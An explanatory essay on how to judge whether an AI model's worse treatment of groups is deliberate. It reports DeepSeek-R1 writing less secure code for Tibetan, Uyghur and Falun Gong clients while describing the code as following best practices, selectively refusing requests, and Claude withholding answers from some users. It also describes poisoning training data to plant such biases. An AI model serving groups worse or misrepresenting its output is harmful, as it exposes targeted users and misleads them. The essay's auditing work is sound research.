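# Deliberate or Accidental: Attributing Intent When an AI Model Treats Some Groups Worse

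## How a model comes to treat groups differently, and who could have meant it

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting it piece by piece from patterns in its training data. Such models do not serve everyone equally well. A group disparity is a measured difference in the quality of a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the group they mention or signal. Finding a disparity takes many prompts and some care, but explaining it is harder because a developer who wanted it and one who never noticed it can produce models that behave the same way.

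The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The US security firm CrowdStrike asked it to write programs and varied who the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the task. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 wrote code with severe security flaws more often when the instructions placed the client in Tibet, or mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

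Nobody outside DeepSeek knows why its model writes less secure code for groups China disfavors. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to tell, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, quoting an earlier Washington Post report, lists three explanations from a CrowdStrike executive and other experts: sabotage under government directives, training data that was uneven or had been tampered with, and a model that inferred without instructions that a rebellious region should get bad code. The records needed to choose between these explanations are not public. DeepSeek did not release its training data with its research paper on R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency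 Report* gives the company zero for disclosing the instructions it issues to people who write training data, which are one of the first places to look for a deliberate choice.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers build a model in stages, and the model can acquire a group-specific behaviour at any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). DeepSeek reports using plain web pages and e-books to pretrain the base model underneath R1.

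At this stage nobody writes down how the model should regard Tibetans. The model learns whatever associations the text contains, and for some groups a few publishers supply much of that text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, for pages from state media. In the Uyghur-language portion, 17.8% of pages came from such outlets, and 58.5% of those pages came from outlets under government control. These figures include the media of every government, not only China's. They also bear only indirectly on R1, because CrowdStrike wrote its prompts in English, and state media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025.

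Developers also make choices in pretraining, mostly about which data to discard. In a public explainer of its training methods, DeepSeek describes automatic filters for hate speech, pornography and spam, followed by algorithmic and manual review to reduce the effect of statistical biases on "the model's values". Such a filter could itself skew what a model learns about a group, for instance by discarding most of the pages that name the group.

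A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers requests. Developers train it to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. They also collect preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers is better, and often use them to train a separate reward model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the main model then generates many answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

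*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company's own account, shows how many people and machines are involved in training a model. The company began with thousands of demonstrations in a conversational style. It then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers on reasoning problems, added another round of demonstrations, and finished with more reinforcement learning that included two reward models. One learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. The other learned to score safety from 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under "predefined safety guidelines".

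Each training ingredient could lead the model to treat groups differently. The demonstrations might contain worse answers for one group, the model that judged the pairs might be biased, and the safety labels might teach that anything friendly to Falun Gong is unsafe. For competition problems, DeepSeek rewarded code by using a compiler and test cases to check whether a program gave correct results. A program can pass such tests and still let an attacker in, so this reward does little to train the model to write secure code for anyone.

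Post-training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions leaned toward words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma versions toward words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers traced the difference back to the pretrained models. These leanings are much milder than writing insecure code for a minority group. But they show that a team can pass on a bias it never selected just by choosing which pretrained model to start from.

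Finally, whoever deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and may also add filters. In the filter that DeepSeek describes for its own service, software compares each user message with a list of keywords and sends any matching conversation to another DeepSeek model, which checks it against written safety standards and can have the reply withdrawn. The standards require compliance with "local policies, laws, and regulations", and their examples of forbidden content include "explaining the significance of cults". Chinese authorities label Falun Gong a cult. The standards also prohibit bias over region, ethnicity or race.

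A filter could explain why a service refuses one group's requests, but not why R1 wrote flawed code. CrowdStrike ran the bare model outside DeepSeek's app and wrote the system prompts itself, so the cause must be in the weights, which are set during pretraining and post-training.

Researchers can sometimes narrow this further by comparing a model before and after post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports this comparison for Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained the base version until its internal activity on harmless text matched that of the post-trained version. The match carried over to other prompts, except those on topics sensitive in China. The same procedure on a Llama model produced no such exception, which suggests that Qwen's sensitivity came from post-training. The researchers decline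 to call it deliberate because their comparison cannot distinguish what a developer installed on purpose from other effects of post-training.

### Four possible origins

Naming a group does not always make code less secure. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested Google's Gemini-2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found that demographic descriptions of the user changed some measures of code quality but produced no systematic pattern in security flaws. The descriptions did not single out groups that a government opposes, so the comparison with R1 is loose. Still, the result suggests that a disparity like R1's needs some particular cause.

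Suppose a coding assistant produces seriously flawed programs for 19 in 100 requests. When the prompt mentions that the client is Velt, an invented religious minority, the rate rises to 27 in 100.

In *deliberate targeting*, someone at the developer trains the model to serve the group worse. For example, a manager at the imaginary company has engineers prepare several thousand demonstrations that answer requests from Velt organisations with programs missing password checks, and the engineers mix these into the post-training data.

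A *policy side effect* also begins with a deliberate decision. The developer trains the model to adopt some attitude or rule about the group, and this causes another harm that nobody intended. Here the company has agreed to present the Velt faith as dangerous, so its staff mark every sympathetic answer as unsafe. None of the training examples involves programming, but the model learns to associate the name with wrongdoing, and this association affects the code it writes.

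In *inherited correlation*, the model learned from its data to associate the group with something bad, and nobody chose this. The company has no policy on the Velt, and its staff have never discussed them. But most web pages that mention the Velt are crime reports or forum posts where beginners share broken scripts for Velt community sites.

In *outside planting*, a third party shapes the training data or the model to harm the group. For example, activists hostile to the Velt might publish hundreds of free software projects under names like "Velt community toolkit", each with a hidden flaw, and wait for the company's web crawler to collect them.

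A tester who sees only the assistant's output records 19 and 27 every time. The differences lie in what somebody decided, and when.

CrowdStrike's preferred guess about R1 is a policy side effect, in which DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values and the model then linked words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The suggestion about uneven code from Tibet or Xinjiang describes an inherited correlation, and the suggestion about tampering fits outside planting if the tampering happened outside the company. A model that infers on its own that rebels deserve bad code does not need a fifth category, because it must have learned from somewhere that the region is rebellious and that rebels should fare worse,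 and the disparity originates wherever it learned those things.

When a government floods the web with its views, an inherited correlation can be hard to distinguish from one planted by outsiders. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes building a multilingual model, cites the Portal Kombat network, more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe, as a reason to filter its training data. The people behind such a network might write identical pages whether they meant them for human readers or meant models to absorb them and treat some group worse. They have planted a correlation only in the second case; in the first, a model that happens to absorb the pages has inherited it.

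### Whose intent is at issue

People within a company can have different intentions, so the list of who at DeepSeek could have meant a model to treat groups differently starts with individual staff. DeepSeek states that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for post-training, and repeats this in the model card for its later V3.2 model. One engineer or annotator could slip in a preference that no manager approved.

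The company is a separate candidate because its leaders set the guidelines and approve the release. They might order worse treatment, or they might learn of it and release the model anyway, which is a different degree of intent. Another company may then build on the model through distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a larger model's answers. CrowdStrike found that a distilled version of R1 often showed stronger biases than the original, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's political censorship carried over to models distilled from it. A company that distils R1 can therefore release a model that treats some groups worse without choosing that or knowing about it.

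A state can influence models through rules. China's 2023 interim regulation on generative AI bans content that could incite subversion or threaten national security, according to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and requires companies to uphold socialist values. These rules concern what a model tells people, so officials could want all of them followed without wanting a Tibetan bank to receive insecure software. There is some evidence that DeepSeek's models follow the official line. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as US models did. This is consistent with a company obeying the rules, but also with a model trained on a lot of Party material.

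States can also influence models without regulating them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, argue that governments shape what models produce by controlling the media that training data comes from. In two audits of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. An outsider with no official power, like the activists in the Velt example, can try to influence models through their training data on a smaller scale.

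The last candidate for having meant it is the model itself. Lin advises using words such as "belief" and "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles, arguing that current models lack unified, human-like beliefs or intentions. One can still ask whether something inside R1 represents Tibetans as adversaries and makes it write worse code for them as a result. Finding such a mechanism would not show whether any person wanted it there.

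### Two terms from discrimination law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or religion. Lawyers usually call it intentional discrimination because the claim depends on the reason for the treatment. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone wanted that result.

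These terms are useful even where no discrimination statute applies to a chatbot's answers. They separate motive from harm, so failing to prove a motive does not settle whether there was harm. They also come from a field with long experience of judging motives that nobody admits to. In an introduction to employment discrimination law for machine-learning researchers, Stanford AI Lab notes that direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is often impossible to obtain. The law therefore allows people to infer motive from differences in treatment, subject to legal tests that give the accused a chance to respond.

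The vocabulary does not fit models exactly. Stanford AI Lab imagines a bank whose model predicts customers' incomes from their gender alone. The model will predict lower incomes for women because that reduces its error, and the Lab calls this disparate treatment even if no one at the bank wished women harm. By that definition, R1's code for Tibetan clients would count as disparate treatment once testers had shown that the word "Tibet" caused the difference. In the ordinary legal sense, the term would also require that a person or organisation had a reason for treating the group differently, and R1's output alone does not show that.

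## Showing that group identity makes the difference

Before asking why R1 writes worse code for Tibetan clients, researchers have to establish that the word "Tibet" makes the code worse. They usually test this with a paired-prompt audit. They write two prompts for the same task that differ only in the group mentioned, send each to the model many times, and compare the answers.

An auditor of the imaginary coding assistant might ask for a login page for a community centre, and then for the same page for a Velt community centre. Because the auditor chooses which requests include the word "Velt", both sets contain the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Logs of real conversations would be less reliable evidence, because Velt users might tend to ask for harder programs, and their code would then have more flaws for that reason alone.

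Models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a secure program on one run and a flawed one on the next. The auditor therefore runs every prompt several times and works out a flaw rate for each task, with the group and without it. The size of the disparity is the average of the differences:

disparity = average over all tasks of (flaw rate with the group − flaw rate without it)

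Running each task more times makes its measured rate more precise. Adding more tasks guards against a result driven by just a few tasks that the group's name could interfere with.

Even two carefully matched prompts differ in more than the group, because one has a phrase that the other lacks. *The Language of Security* (2026) removes one clause, phrase or modifier at a time from coding requests in an existing security dataset, and concludes that phrasing at this level affects how secure the code is. An audit therefore also needs neutral phrases for comparison, such as "based in Norway". If those worsen the code as much as "run by the Velt" does, the group's identity is not the cause.

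### Labels, signals and tasks

Adding an explicit label such as "run by Uyghurs" is the cleanest way to test whether the group itself matters, because the rest of the request stays the same. It is also somewhat artificial, since few people mention their religion when they ask for a login page.

Other audits use a correlated signal, which tends to go with membership of a group without stating it, such as a dialect or the mistakes typical of people writing in a second language. This is closer to how real users reveal who they are, but these signals also carry other information. Experiments in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) showed that models introduce more security flaws as requests become less clear, complete and consistent. If Velt users tend to write less clear English, they will get less secure code even from a model that has not inferred they are Velt.

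An auditor can separate the effect of the word "Velt" from the effect of unclear English by testing four versions of each request: clear and unclear English, each with and without the word. If the word worsens the code even when the English is clear, unclear writing cannot explain the difference. If only clarity matters, Velt users still get worse service, but so does everyone else who writes unclearly.

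A test can also change the task along with the group, but the result is then much harder to interpret. In a follow-up to its main study, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a signup form and an admin panel but no authentication, so anyone could open the admin panel and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected the stored passwords badly or not at all. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were milder. The comparison is a useful illustration, but it cannot show how much worse the word "Uyghurs" makes the code, because the two websites may have differed in difficulty and the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive terms at once.

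### The audit of DeepSeek-R1

The main study, which CrowdStrike published in November 2025, used explicit labels. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography, and varied the system prompt. Every system prompt began by describing the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added a context, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

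The published list has 12 general contexts and 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each, plus 13 named organisations, mostly large US companies. Pairing every context with every place or group and adding the 13 organisations gives 121 configurations, the same number that CrowdStrike reports. With 50 tasks, that makes 6,050 different prompts. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 per model, and had another language model score the security of every program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

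R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt specified an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%. In one example, R1 wrote a secure program for handling PayPal transactions when the prompt named no client. When the client was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, read users' data in an unsafe way and produced a program that was not valid in its programming language. Its reply still described the program as following PayPal's best practices.

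CrowdStrike tested a distilled version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found biases that were often stronger than R1's. Because the two models have different weights, the bias is less likely to be a fluke of one set of weights. To tell whether the distilled model's bias came from R1's answers, researchers would need to run the same audit on the Llama model before DeepSeek trained it.

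R1 also refused outright to write code for some groups. It refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CrowdStrike could read that reasoning. Before refusing, R1 wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, and occasionally wrote that helping Falun Gong "might be against policies". It then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

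The Washington Post had already reported some of the study's results in September 2025, in an article that Slashdot quotes. They included results for a condition that the November post lists without figures, in which the client was the militant group Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of those requests, and when it did write industrial control software for the group, the flaw rate was much higher than usual.

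| What the system prompt mentioned | Flawed code | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | Washington Post, in Slashdot |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | Washington Post, in Slashdot |

### How far the numbers go

Each configuration has 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each), so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, 19% is 47 or 48. To see whether luck could produce a gap of that size, one divides it by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that random variation alone would typically produce:

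z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the flaw rate in the two sets combined. If the words "industrial control system based in Tibet" made no difference, a z at least this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 100. The data are compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 16 percentage points.

CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to choose from, so that result is weaker evidence than it would be if only one had been tested against the baseline. If none of the 120 had any effect, about six would still pass the usual 5% test, and around three of those would seem to make the code worse. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, z has to reach about 3.5, well above the 2.2 found here. CrowdStrike states that several modifiers, including Tibet, had statistically significant effects, but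 it does not explain how it tested them or whether it corrected for multiple comparisons.

The comparison between 19% and 27.2% is also weak because it changes two things at once. The Tibetan prompt mentions an industrial control system, and the baseline does not. According to the Washington Post, this was the riskiest kind of software to ask R1 for, with 22.8% of answers flawed even without any mention of Tibet. If that figure describes one configuration, it represents 57 programs out of 250, compared with 68 for Tibet. The z-score then drops to about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. So nearly half of the headline increase seems to come from the kind of software, and the rest is too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of this size.

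The full data might still be strong evidence. CrowdStrike combined Tibet with 12 contexts, so it has 3,000 responses that mention Tibet and 3,000 that mention no place or group in the same 12 contexts. If the gap between 22.8% and 27.2% held across all of them, z would be almost 4. CrowdStrike's statement about significant effects may well rest on pooled comparisons like this, but the company did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check them.

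All these calculations wrongly treat every response as independent evidence, when the responses come from only 50 tasks. The Tibetan condition produced about 20 more flawed programs than the baseline. Four tasks could account for nearly all of them, if R1 always solved those four securely without the extra words and never with them. The audit would then have found something odd about four tasks, and it would be risky to generalise to a Tibetan client's other requests. The right analysis is to calculate the difference in flaw rate for each task and measure how much the 50 differences vary. The evidence might turn out stronger or weaker than calculated above, since using the same tasks in both conditions also removes some of the noise.

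Then there is the judge. A human annotator at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the model's verdicts on which code was vulnerable were 91% accurate. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every group, the mistakes hide part of the disparity:

observed gap = true gap × (share of flawed programs it catches + share of secure programs it clears − 1)

If the judge correctly scores 91% of secure programs and 91% of insecure ones, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. Mistakes that depend on the group are more worrying. If R1's code for the Tibetan client mentions Tibet in its comments, and this makes the judge wrongly fail an extra one in ten secure programs, that alone would add about 8 points, which is the entire gap. An auditor can prevent this by removing every trace of the group before scoring. CrowdStrike does not report doing so, and 85 checks spread over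 121 configurations are far too few to show whether the judge wrongly failed more programs for some groups than for others.

The evidence from refusals is stronger. According to the Washington Post, Islamic State and Falun Gong were the only groups or regions R1 refused outright. Even if the 45% for Falun Gong describes just one configuration, it means more than 110 refusals, compared with none for any group or region besides these two. That difference would remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Refusals are also much easier to recognise than security flaws.

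The Islamic State result is the strongest of the published flaw rates, although refusals complicate it. No whole number of programs out of 250 gives 42.1%, so the figure probably excludes requests that R1 refused. Forty flawed programs out of 95 would fit, and would give a z of about 3.6 against the 22.8% rate for the same software with no group named. But R1 may have refused some kinds of tasks more readily than others. The programs it wrote would then come from a different mix of tasks, and the two conditions would no longer be properly paired.

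Settling these questions would require the 50 tasks, the judge's instructions, R1's responses and the flaw rate for every configuration, none of which CrowdStrike published. It also did not publish flaw rates for the Western models with the sensitive words added, so "Tibet" could make their code worse too. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. Those prompts also named a place, which hints that extra words alone do not make the code worse.

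### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a researcher in the AI safety training programme MATS, describes four failed attempts to reproduce the study with a colleague. They first copied CrowdStrike's method, using 20 tasks, five runs each, two of the sensitive phrases and a control. They then replaced the five-point score with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. Next, they tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public security test that checks code with conventional software instead of a language model. They found no noticeable difference in any of the four attempts.

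The failure to detect a gap is only weak evidence against one. Running 20 tasks five times each gives 100 responses per condition. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment of that size would detect the gap less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 410 responses per condition, which is more than CrowdStrike had for any single configuration.

The baseline was also very different. In the first attempt, the judge rated 85% of R1's programs vulnerable even when the prompt contained no sensitive phrase, which left little room for any group to get worse code. An increase in the odds as large as the one CrowdStrike found would raise 85% only to about 90%. One commenter read the programs and concluded that R1's code really was that insecure, while gersonkroiz thought the tasks or the judge's instructions might explain the high rate and noted that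 neither researcher had a background in security. The CyberSecEval attempt is the most informative of the four because it was larger and did not rely on a language model to judge the code, but it used different tasks from CrowdStrike's.

The public evidence for R1's insecure code consists of one company's incompletely reported study and a replication that was too small to overturn it. The refusals clearly show that R1 treats Falun Gong differently. It is plausible that R1 also writes less secure code for Tibetans, but this is much less certain than most news coverage of the study suggested.

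### When the user has a nationality

The persona study from section 1, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, is a useful contrast because it published its full tables. Its prompts described the user instead of the client. The study combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience into 18 personas, added a neutral prompt with no description, and used each version with the same 1,055 programming puzzles.

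Google's Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with a persona. It did worse with every one of the 18 personas than with the neutral prompt. Eight of these differences were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained significant after correction for 18 comparisons, and CrowdStrike made far more comparisons than that. The remaining persona was a junior Indian developer who is non-binary. Gemini solved 78 puzzles with the neutral prompt that it failed with this persona, and 40 with this persona that it failed with the neutral prompt. If the persona made no difference, those 118 puzzles should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

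OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. It solved 36.7% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and 41.2% on average with a nationality persona, and all 18 improvements remained significant after correction. But GPT-OSS often ran out of space before finishing an answer, 275 times with the neutral prompt and only about 203 times with the average persona. The published percentages are consistent with counting every missing answer as a failure. Among completed answers, the success rate was about 49.6% with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with the personas. The model still provided different service, but most of the 4.5-point gap seems to come from how often it finished an answer rather than how often its finished answers were correct.

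The study found no systematic pattern in security flaws, but it had little chance of finding one, because competition puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases and so offer few opportunities to write dangerous code. An automatic scanner flagged only 40 problems in about 20,000 programs by Gemini, all of them minor. For GPT-OSS it flagged 916, almost all minor, with between 34 and 71 for each persona and 48 for the neutral prompt. In the replication of CrowdStrike's study, by contrast, there were so many flaws that extra ones were hard to see. Neither result rules out an effect on security in tasks of medium difficulty.

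The personas did affect the text around the code. About two thirds of Gemini's responses contained a greeting from the user's culture, such as "Hola" or "Namaste", and about a third contained text in the user's language, although the prompts were in English. An auditor who counted any change in the output as a disparity would find one almost everywhere. Showing a group disparity, in the sense used here, requires a measure of quality, but harmless changes can affect some of these measures. For example, Gemini's programs scored lower on maintainability for every persona, but the authors warn that comments in another language can change the line counts used to calculate that score.

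### When the user writes like an outsider

Chatbots may also give some people worse answers to simple factual questions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and tested three models that have since been replaced: GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers of English than with no biography. On school science questions the drops were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not significant. Accuracy dropped most for non-native speakers with little schooling.

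Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography of the user. Some of these refusals mocked the user's supposed way of speaking. The model also withheld answers about subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and the September 11 attacks from less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

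This resembles R1's refusals of Falun Gong, though on a much smaller scale. Yet it is hard to think why Anthropic, which makes Claude, would want to keep facts about anatomy from Iranians with little schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest causes that don't involve intent. The training data may contain prejudice against non-native speakers, and human raters who know little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes. They did not test these explanations, so the study does not establish what caused the disparity, but it does show that selective refusal can occur without an obvious motive.

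Many of the biographies were crude because a language model wrote them and gave the less educated users exaggerated speech. Some also stated where the user came from while imitating how such a person might write. If accuracy falls with these biographies, it is unclear whether the tested model was responding to the stated origin, the writing style or the caricature.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave models no label or instruction to treat the writer as Chinese. They took requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They controlled five features separately: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 openly available models.

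The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same flaws. For each extra point a prompt scored on one feature, on a four-point scale, the answer's overall quality tended to be 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger tended to score about 0.21 points higher. Among the prompt features, content and mechanics mattered most. But when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar tended to get slightly worse answers.

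Some of this effect may have little to do with fluency in the usual sense. "Content" here covers how relevant and well developed the ideas in the prompt are, so a prompt with a low score may give the model less useful information. The quality scores also came from a language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human judges. Still, a model can serve non-native speakers worse without any information about who they are, because it gives weaker answers to weaker prompts. This would be a serious problem for an audit that compared R1's answers to real Tibetans and real Americans, but it matters little for CrowdStrike's study, where the coding tasks were identical and only the label changed.

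### From a difference to a reason

A sound paired-prompt audit proves that adding the group to the prompt changes what the model produces. Most studies of discrimination among people can't support such a strong causal claim, because researchers can't repeat the same interview with the same applicant and change only the applicant's ethnicity. The audit's result applies to the system the auditor tested, and the model's name may not be enough to identify that system. Two auditors can correctly report opposite results for "DeepSeek-R1" if they test different copies of it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models. R1's answers deviated consistently from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

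The causal claim covers only how the prompt affects the answer. All four possible origins of the disparity lie earlier, in how the model got its weights. Even an audit of the Velt assistant with thousands of tasks and a flawless judge would therefore measure the disparity more exactly without identifying its origin.

Testing more groups can narrow the possibilities a little. The Washington Post's figures suggest that R1's code worsens more for Islamic State than for Tibet. Western governments also oppose Islamic State, so a list of Beijing's political opponents does not fit the pattern very well. R1 may instead write worse code for any group it learned to classify as bad. But a developer could have caused that deliberately, or it could have come from ordinary news reports that nobody selected for the purpose.

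Some readers of the study have nonetheless drawn conclusions about purpose. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the study highlights "growing combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage", and espionage implies intent. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, more cautiously describes the flawed code as a direct consequence of the system's "use and training", which would be true under any of the four origins. CrowdStrike's own guess is that training in Party values spilled over into code, but it presents this only as plausible and ran no experiment to test it.

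## What it means to intend worse treatment

Suppose DeepSeek's engineers testified that they had trained R1 to disapprove of Falun Gong and had never thought about what this would do to its code. Some listeners would conclude that DeepSeek had intentionally treated the group worse, and others that the insecure code was an accident. They could disagree even if they accepted all the same facts, because people use "intentional" for several different states of mind.

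### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

US criminal law has precise terms for these states of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, ranks four levels of fault. All four can describe a training decision, such as the one at the imaginary company whose staff marked every sympathetic answer about the Velt as unsafe, and whose assistant then wrote worse code for Velt clients.

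The company acted *purposely* if worse code was its "conscious object", meaning that it chose the labels in order to spoil the code. It acted *knowingly* if it was aware that worse code was "practically certain" to follow, whether or not it wanted that. It acted *recklessly* if it consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for example if an engineer warned that the labels might damage answers on other subjects and the managers went ahead without checking. It acted *negligently* if nobody thought of such a risk but they should have. For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. If even a careful developer would have missed the risk, the company is not at fault at any level. Whether a careful developer would have missed it depends on how predictable such side effects are.

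The Code applies these levels separately to each part of an offence, so the company can be purposeful about the disapproval and only negligent about the insecure code. Likewise, evidence that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 political attitudes would show purpose about the attitudes, but showing purpose about the insecure code would require separate evidence.

The threshold for knowledge also differs between future results and existing facts. A person knows that a result will follow only if they are practically certain of it. A person knows that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe the opposite. Worse code for the Velt is a future result while the company is training its assistant, but by the release date it is an existing fact about the finished model. A manager who strongly suspects the gap by then and cancels the audit to avoid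 seeing it would count as knowing about it.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Knowing that a policy will disadvantage a group is not enough to violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The leading Supreme Court case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every military veteran who passed a civil service exam above every applicant who was not a veteran, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney earned the second-highest score on an exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. Her lawyers argued that the harm to women was so inevitable that the legislature must have intended it, but the Court rejected that argument.

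Seven of the nine justices disagreed. They accepted that legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But they held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course at least in part "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the court required purpose, but the harm did not have to be the only aim, or even the main one.

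The court treated inevitability as evidence of intent. When a rule is certain to harm a group, a judge can strongly infer that somebody wanted the harm, but the justices called this inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". In this case, other evidence outweighed the inference. Massachusetts had favoured veterans since 1884, initially to help Civil War veterans, and had always offered the benefit to veterans of either sex.

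Tort law, which covers private lawsuits for damages, uses a wider definition of intent. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, cites the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, under which a person intends a consequence if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain. By that standard, the Massachusetts legislature did intend to disadvantage women.

The rule in Feeney's case did not mention sex. But when a law explicitly sorts people by race, the court presumes it invalid whatever its motive. The Velt company's labelling rule combines the two situations. It names the Velt, so the company cannot claim it was neutral about how the assistant describes their faith. The rule does not mention programming, however, so the question for the code is still whether the company adopted the rule partly because the code would get worse.

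### Means and side effects

Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar line in *Intention* (1957). She argued that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not others, and that asking the person "Why?" reveals which. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside. He also casts a shadow on the rockery as he pumps, but he wouldn't mention the shadow when explaining what he is doing. A staff member at the Velt company might answer, "I'm marking this unsafe to follow the guidelines," and the manager, "We wrote the guidelines to keep our licence." If nobody answering honestly would mention worse code, nobody intended it.

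In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman distinguished intended from merely expected effects by what people go on to do. He compared two bomber pilots who expect to kill the same children. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy, and the other bombs a weapons factory next to it. If the children leave before the raid, the terror bomber has to find another way to kill civilians, while the other pilot can carry on as planned. A developer's records might show a similar difference. If a test shows that code for the Velt is still fine, a company that intended to spoil it will add more flawed examples, while one that wanted only the disapproval will do nothing, or be relieved.

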